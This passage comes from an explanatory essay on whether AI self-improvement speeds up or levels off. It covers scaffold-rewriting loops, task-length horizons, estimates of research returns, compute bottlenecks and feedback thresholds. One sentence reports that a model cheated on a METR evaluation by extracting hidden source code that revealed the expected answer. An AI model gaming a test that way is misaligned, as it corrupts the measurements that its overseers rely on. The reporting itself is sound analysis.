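These averages include tasks that were already solved and could not improve further, so part of the decline reflects the shrinking number of unsolved tasks. Among Sonnet's runs that could still improve, the share that did fell from 42% in the second round to 36% in the third and 22% in the fourth. This decline is gentler, and even it could have arisen because the tasks still unsolved in the fourth round were the hardest. The loop also stopped as soon as a repair passed, so the effect of later rounds on the easier tasks is unknown.

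The choice of model mattered far more than the number of rounds. Sonnet fully solved 71% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the feedback, and Haiku solved 29% to 38%. Telling the agent which tests still failed made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions in which developers at a software company worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. In the typical session, the later changes were about half the size of the earlier ones.

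The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed, so it doesn't necessarily show that an AI agent is running out of improvements. In the human sessions, each change was on average about 86% as large as the one before, compared with 77% in the AI sessions. People generally write most of a program first and polish it afterwards. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line correction can make a program work. The cause of the levelling off therefore remains open, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. They propose an experiment giving the same model progressively better tools, but they have not run it.

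### Three ways to produce a plateau

Most agents that rewrite their own code keep the same underlying model and the same tasks throughout, and measure their progress with noisy tests. Any one of these is enough to make the improvements level off.

A fixed model limits what any scaffold can achieve. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, could solve another 25 with better code, and cannot solve the other 15 with any code it can write. If each accepted change solves a third of the tasks still within reach, the first three changes add about 8, 6 and 4 tasks, and the score approaches 85. How close an agent is to this limit depends on the model and the task. On ALE-Bench, Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash with the rewritten scaffold outscored Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original one, by 1,858 to 1,796. On MLE-Bench, the rewritten scaffold made no measurable difference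 to Fable 5.

A fixed set of tasks limits how high an agent can score. All five agents in the household simulation reached 100%, after which the test could not have measured any further improvement. Bugs in the scoring program can lower the limit. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first ran their scoring program on 50 repairs known to be correct, bugs made it reject 23 of them. If they had not checked, an agent might have seemed to stop improving at about half of the tasks, when it could not have scored higher.

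One way noisy tests flatten the curve is by giving a version a lucky score that every later proposal must beat. Among 100 equally good versions, as in the earlier example, the best score is about 2.5 standard errors too high. A new version that is truly one standard error better has only about a 7% chance of beating it. The agent could retest the current best version to remove the luck, but confirming small gains takes many test runs, as calculated earlier.

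Noise can also produce a convincing learning curve when nothing has improved. In the model where every proposal is worthless, the best score rises by an average of 1.5 standard errors after nine proposals, 2.5 after 99 and 3.2 after 999. The chance of a proposal being accepted falls from 50% for the first to 1% for the 99th. The agent appears to improve quickly and then meet diminishing returns, but a test on new tasks would show no gain.

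### From one model to the next

The results are different when the model itself changes. Anthropic gives successive Claude models the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small language model. By the company's own measurements, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That is a 17-fold increase in eleven months, or a doubling about every 2.7 months.

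This is consistent with the plateaus within a single loop. A new model can solve problems that its predecessor could not solve with any scaffold, so gains may resume after they have levelled off with the old model. But the gains between models come from everything that goes into making one, including new data, far more compute and the work of many researchers. The test shows that newer models write better training code, but it does not measure how much that code contributes to making the next model, and the task is much smaller than training a leading model.

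The choice of unit matters here too. A 3-fold speed-up removes 67% of the running time and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98%, so any further speed-up can save less than two percentage points more on a single run. But for a developer who can use the faster code to do more runs on the same hardware, another doubling in speed would be worth as much as the first.

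## Do small gains in accuracy still make an agent much more capable?

A flattening loss curve means that later gains in accuracy are small. Small gains can still matter a great deal when a task takes many steps and one mistake ruins it.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, makes its errors independently, and never repairs one. It then completes $H$ steps in a row with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ gives the longest task that the agent completes that often:

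$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The first improvement in the table raises accuracy by nine percentage points and the last by less than a tenth of a point, yet each makes the longest task about ten times as long. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of the longest task.

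*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. To go from 8 steps to 16, accuracy must rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 16 to 32 takes only another 2.1 points. On a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that with any fixed error rate, success becomes very unlikely once a task is long enough. The two conclusions are compatible, and which one matters more depends on how fast the error rate falls.

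Returns to compute can diminish even when output is measured by the length of task an agent can complete. If the error rate is proportional to the reducible loss, and that loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, doubling the compute makes the longest task only 11% longer. Each extra unit of compute then adds fewer steps than the one before. Returns would rise only if doubling the compute more than halved the error rate. Irreducible errors also limit task length. If 0.1% of steps always go wrong, the longest task the agent can complete half the time is at most 693 steps.

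### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models stay accurate on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

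All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, while a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The first turn overstates the models' accuracy, since they only have to add a number to zero. They were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the total. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains from size did not visibly shrink, but Sinha and colleagues had only three or four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

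The errors were not independent either. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total from earlier turns did not count against the model. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but their accuracy still fell when it had some.

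Self-conditioning cannot shorten $H$ as defined above, because that definition counts a task as failed at the first error. It matters when an agent could still recover, because one mistake then makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues examined recorded failures on three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

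Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
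| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

If the formula holds, being 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step let GPT-5 complete five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4. These counts are rough because each model had only 20 to 50 trials. All four models also date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on this task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient.

### Catching mistakes

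An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete much longer tasks at the same accuracy. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, errors remain on only 0.1% of steps, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

Frequent checks can also make further gains in accuracy much less valuable. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 37%. But if a reliable verifier checks the work after every ten steps and any block that fails is redone, the agent finishes after an average of about 1,106 steps at 99% accuracy and 1,010 at 99.9%. The higher accuracy then saves only about 9% of the work.

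### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR does not count a task as long if people could easily split it into independent parts, so adding up a list of numbers would not qualify.

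*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Falling loss alone would probably not have produced growth this fast. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, better algorithms triple its effect, and the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss. With the exponent of 0.154, task length would double only about every 20 months. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the loss, or most of the growth comes from other sources, such as reinforcement learning, better tools and repair.

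METR's results also do not look like independent slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Making slightly fewer slips might not help much on the tasks that an agent always fails.

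OpenAI's internal figures also show that success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Since March, the success rate had doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. If errors were independent, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks, but this comparison is rough because the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

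The longest horizons are hard to measure. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until recently. METR (2026) also found that its horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, came out that November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress on judgment was less clear. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that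 METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. From company data, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark results gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since specialists may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. The remaining factor of three or four could be because real work is messier than a test with automatic scoring.

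### When errors keep doubling

In a chaotic system, greater precision gains far less. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If the error starts at $\delta$, doubles every $T$ days, and ruins the forecast when it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$t = T \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. The table compares how the same reductions in error affect this forecast and an agent that starts at 99% accuracy per step.

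| Error compared with the start | Steps completed half the time | Length of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 10 days |
| 1/10 | 693 | 16.6 days |
| 1/100 | 6,931 | 23.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 69,314 | 29.9 days |

Each tenfold reduction in error makes the longest task ten times as long but adds only 6.6 days to the forecast. If the starting error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent measurements, each additional 6.6 days takes 100 times as many measurements.

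In a 2016 passage quoted by Sotala, Neil Lawrence used this limit on forecasting to argue against the idea of runaway intelligence. He added that reducing a model's uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. Because intelligent decisions rely on predictions, he concluded that intelligence probably has a limit too, just as machining can never be infinitely precise, though he expected that limit to be far above human intelligence.

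His argument is strongest for decisions that an agent has to make far in advance. Sotala replies that an agent needs to predict which actions will serve its goals, and that it may be able to do this even when the outcome is very uncertain. He takes the examples of poker and warfare from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Nobody can be sure how a hand or a battle will end, but the best moves still raise the chance of winning. An agent can also respond to events it did not foresee. Sotala cites Tetlock's view that his superforecasters might not have predicted the attacks of September 11, 2001, but could have forecast much of what followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

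An agent that can keep correcting its plan needs only short forecasts. In the example above, if the agent measures the temperature every day, an error grows by a factor of only 1.4 before the next correction. Measuring again helps only while the plan can still change. A farmer can decide each morning whether to water the crops, but has to choose what to plant months before the harvest.

### Small edges over a rival

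In a competition, an agent only has to do better than its opponent. Suppose it has a 51% chance of winning each independent round. It will be ahead about 58% of the time after 101 rounds, 74% after 1,001, and 98% after 10,001. In a single round, the same edge raises its chance of winning by only one percentage point.

A small advantage can be very valuable when only the winner is rewarded. If two agents race to prove the same theorem and only the first gets credit, finishing 1% sooner can earn an agent all of the credit.

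The value of such an edge depends on what the rival does. In Andy Jones's Hex experiments, doubling an agent's compute gave it a clear advantage over an unchanged opponent. If the opponent doubles its compute too, both play better but neither has an advantage. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, two players who never make a mistake will always draw, however much more one of them can calculate.

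### When accuracy is already sufficient

Suppose a machine reads the postcodes on 10,000 letters a day, and each misread letter costs a dollar to redirect. Improving its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% saves \$90 a day. The next tenfold cut in errors saves \$9, and the one after that saves 90 cents. Returns diminish here because one misread letter does not affect the others.

More accuracy, like more computation, helps an agent only if it changes a decision. A bank that lends whenever the estimated risk of default is below 5% will approve a loan whether it estimates the risk at 1.2% or 1.4%.

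### From loss to ability

A language model's loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts, and most of them may have little effect on whether a task succeeds. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, one of which determines whether the model uses the right method. If the model picks the right method half the time, this choice contributes only 0.0007 to its average loss. Getting it right every time could double the success rate but would barely lower the loss. Better predictions of punctuation might lower the loss much more without changing the success rate.

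To judge an agent's ability from a loss curve, a researcher therefore has to know which predictions the task depends on, how quickly errors in them fall, and how many of them must be right in a row. It also matters whether anyone can catch mistakes with little effort, and whether the remaining failures are random slips or problems the agent can never solve. If the task involves the outside world or a rival, the researcher also needs to know how fast errors grow between corrections and how good the rival is. The answers vary widely even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for running and serving models.

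## Can improvement speed up despite diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns lower what an agent gains from each unit of effort. The pace of improvement also depends on how much effort goes in, and a better agent may be able to put in more. Bostrom's equation, which Benthall set out to challenge, contains both:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort to improve it, and $R$ is its resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and resistance grows as $I^p$, then $dI/dt$ is proportional to $I^{1-p}$, and each doubling of intelligence takes $2^p$ times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is set to one year.

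| $p$ | Resistance | Growth | Time for the fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves when intelligence doubles | Infinite after two years | 1.5 months |
| 0 | Constant | Exponential | 1 year |
| 1/2 | Grows as the square root of intelligence | Quadratic | 2.8 years |
| 1 | Proportional to intelligence | Linear | 8 years |
| 2 | Grows as the square of intelligence | Slower than linear | 64 years |

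For any $p$ between 0 and 1, growth is polynomial, and each year adds more intelligence than the last even though each doubling takes longer. Economists usually reserve "acceleration" for a rising growth rate, which here requires $p$ below zero.

Benthall's steady growth is the case $p = 1$. His version adds a constant to both effort and resistance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

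The constant $\beta_o$ stands for outside help, such as a team of human researchers. As $I$ grows, both constants become negligible and the pace approaches $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. Benthall expects resistance to rise because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for the rest. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post that also derives linear growth, suggests that a more intelligent system may also take more intelligence to understand.

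These are reasons for $p$ to be positive, but they do not show that it is 1. The value also depends on the unit of intelligence, and Benthall points out that Bostrom never gave one. Suppose an index rises by one point whenever the longest task an agent can finish doubles in length. If an agent's index score grows linearly, the length of its longest task grows exponentially.

### Why r above 1 means acceleration

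Economists avoid this problem by measuring something countable, such as how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed set of computers can run. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two copies.

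If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes 4.5. The first three doublings then last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In both cases each doubling takes more work than the last, but progress slows only if the work grows faster than the number of copies.

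The returns parameter $r$ expresses this as a number. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, twice as many copies share that work, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

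At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but only 0.89 times as long. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort and 1.35 times as long. The next table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
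| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

In Bostrom's equation, $p$ equals $1/r - 1$, so Benthall's linear growth corresponds to $r = 0.5$.

When $r$ is above 1, whether returns diminish depends on the unit. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, so returns measured in doublings diminish. But each doubling also adds twice as many copies as the one before, so returns measured in copies rise. The claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" is about doublings or percentages, and it is compatible with acceleration.

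These figures hold only if doubling the number of researchers doubles their useful output. In practice, researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number raised useful output by only 41%, an $r$ of 1.2 measured from head counts would still mean acceleration, but each doubling would take 0.94 times as long as the last.

### Estimates of r

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If both triple every year, $r$ is 1. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields.

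| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its plausible values range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI also used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for effort, which doesn't account for changes in the researchers' quality or the computers they had. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one.

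Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimate for two things that efficiency figures leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training, and software progress brings new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones. They thought each of these might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, which brought their estimate to between 1 and 4. But hardware grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, and this may explain some of the gains. To estimate $r$ with hardware held fixed, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

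That range is too wide to settle the question. In the table above, ten doublings take anywhere from just over three months to 85 years across that range. The adjustments are also judgements, not measurements. In addition, $r$ may change over time. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of computers can run. They see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability, so the fall could come late.

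The philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips at a regular pace eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

This example is only weak evidence for Thorstad. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, which puts $r$ at about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. Chip progress did not accelerate explosively, but denser chips were not doing the research needed to design their successors. The economy as a whole is better evidence for Thorstad, because research effort has grown faster than income per person for many decades.

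Thorstad also argues that growth in computing power does not bring proportional growth in intelligence. In chess and several other fields, exponentially more computation has produced roughly linear improvement. This objection applies to the equations above, which count copies of a researcher but don't measure how intelligent each one is. Having a thousand times as many copies may help much less than having one much better researcher. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that such models describe a "labour explosion", but treats them as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also choose to work on their intelligence.

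### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI research needs computers as well as researchers, since most ideas need to be tested in experiments. If hardware stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each has a thousandth as much computing time as before. The effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

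Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into a single measure of research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. With $\sigma = 2$, research effort rises 30-fold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it does not quite double, and no number of researchers could raise it above 2.

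When $\sigma < 1$, fixed compute caps research effort. Software progress could still accelerate, but only if each percentage improvement became easier to find as software advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion. When $\sigma > 1$, labour can make up for the missing experiments, and the outcome depends on $r$ as before.

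To estimate $\sigma$, they looked at how companies responded to prices. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing, it will buy much more computing per researcher when computing becomes cheap relative to wages. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

The alternative model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The two models give different results because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but leading models grew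 so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong.

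The main disagreement is over how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's results from much smaller models. Tireless AI researchers might also design experiments better, remove bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Work on prompts and scaffolds needs little compute.

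In Whitfill and Wu's second model, extrapolating from small experiments removes the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it. More efficient algorithms do not help either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the leading model by the same proportion. Evidence that the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade grew with scale suggests that at least some discoveries need large experiments. Eth and Davidson add that growing hardware kept making experiments possible at new scales, each with its own easy discoveries, and this would stop if hardware were fixed.

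### Data and other slow parts

Data could hold research back in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, an agent that works only on its learning algorithm neglects the larger source of improvement. Better filtering of web text may help only once, but reinforcement learning tasks could be easier to expand because AI systems can help build them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* supports the opposite view, that most new algorithms get more out of each example and so make a data shortage less serious. There are hardly any public estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

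A shortage of data may affect some abilities much more than others. Software and mathematics have many problems whose answers can be checked automatically, while good data on long-term judgement is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get better and better at improving algorithms while their usefulness in most other work grows no faster than before. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. However, an advance in algorithms, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could also make AI systems more useful in other work.

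Even within AI research, the parts that improve slowly come to use most of the compute. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed of the chip, no rewrite can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that lasts until the unimproved parts account for most of the compute. They expect AI systems to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

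### How strong is the feedback today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It is taken to be 1, because algorithms, staff and chips have all grown about threefold a year. The last factor is how much capability an improvement in algorithms brings. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The middle factor is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the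 product of the three factors to exceed 1.

Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic published a survey with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have taken a 12-fold gain.

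The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that engineers' labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different threshold if the other figures stay the same.

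| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for acceleration. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start. This growth shows that OpenAI's researchers use AI far more than they did, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

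Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle factor from spending. The method multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Even at 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers for the loop to reach the threshold. At 0.15, the whole budget would not quite be enough. The range comes from a 2023 study of older models, so it may be out of date.

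Other company figures show improvement but don't measure the self-improvement loop itself. Anthropic counted about eight times as many lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But more code may not lead to more discoveries, and good decisions speed up research only if decisions were holding it back. Leading models also outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but still fail most of the complex debugging tasks in the companies' own tests.

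An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments, data and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

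### Losses and delays between rounds

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up work on their successors but friction reduces the gain. An idea may fail its evaluation, be delayed by a lack of computing time, or be left out of the next model.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives such losses a place in the equations. His measure of the feedback resembles Yudkowsky's $k$:

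$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of this increase that survives the development process, and $\sigma$ (no longer the elasticity of substitution) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 30%, half of that survives, and further progress becomes 10% harder, then $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.5 and small improvements grow from one round to the next. If only a quarter survives, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 0.75 and the improvements shrink each round.

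If capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this is the same ratio that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, and their figures give a value of about 0.56. Burtsev does not estimate it, but proposes measuring each part over several development cycles, along with the length of a cycle and how much laboratories learn from one another.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to the ratio $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up the gains and the growth in difficulty equally, so the ratio stays the same. Progress can therefore be fast while the ratio is below 1, and it can look ordinary just after the ratio has passed 1 because the amplification is slow at first.

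Feedback can speed up progress considerably even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ never reaches 1, yet feedback cuts the time needed to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74. In his most extreme scenario, it takes five years. He chose the numbers to show the range of possible behaviour, not to make forecasts.

Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none would alone. If each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's, the combined ratio is 1.1. But any fixed approach to AI eventually runs out of improvements. Growing difficulty then pushes the ratio back below 1, and only a new approach can raise it again.

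Each round also takes time, because someone has to train, test and deploy the new system before it can help with the next round. If $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.5 and a round takes six months, a small gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers there are.

Eth and Davidson reply that rounds could get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

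When $r$ is above 1, the equations reach infinity at a definite date. Nobody takes this literally, but the equations may fit well for a while before growth hits some limit. Ord shows that even a temporary fit requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, capability stays finite at every date, although growth can still be faster than exponential. For instance, efficiency might rise from 10 to 100 in one period, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The shortest possible round may therefore matter as much as $r$.

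### The case for expecting acceleration

Full automation would greatly increase the amount of research even if it didn't set off an explosion. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They also estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that automation might shorten this to one or two months. If the first doubling took one month and $r = 0.7$, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

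The increase could come more slowly. The first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But as software became more efficient, the same hardware would support more copies.

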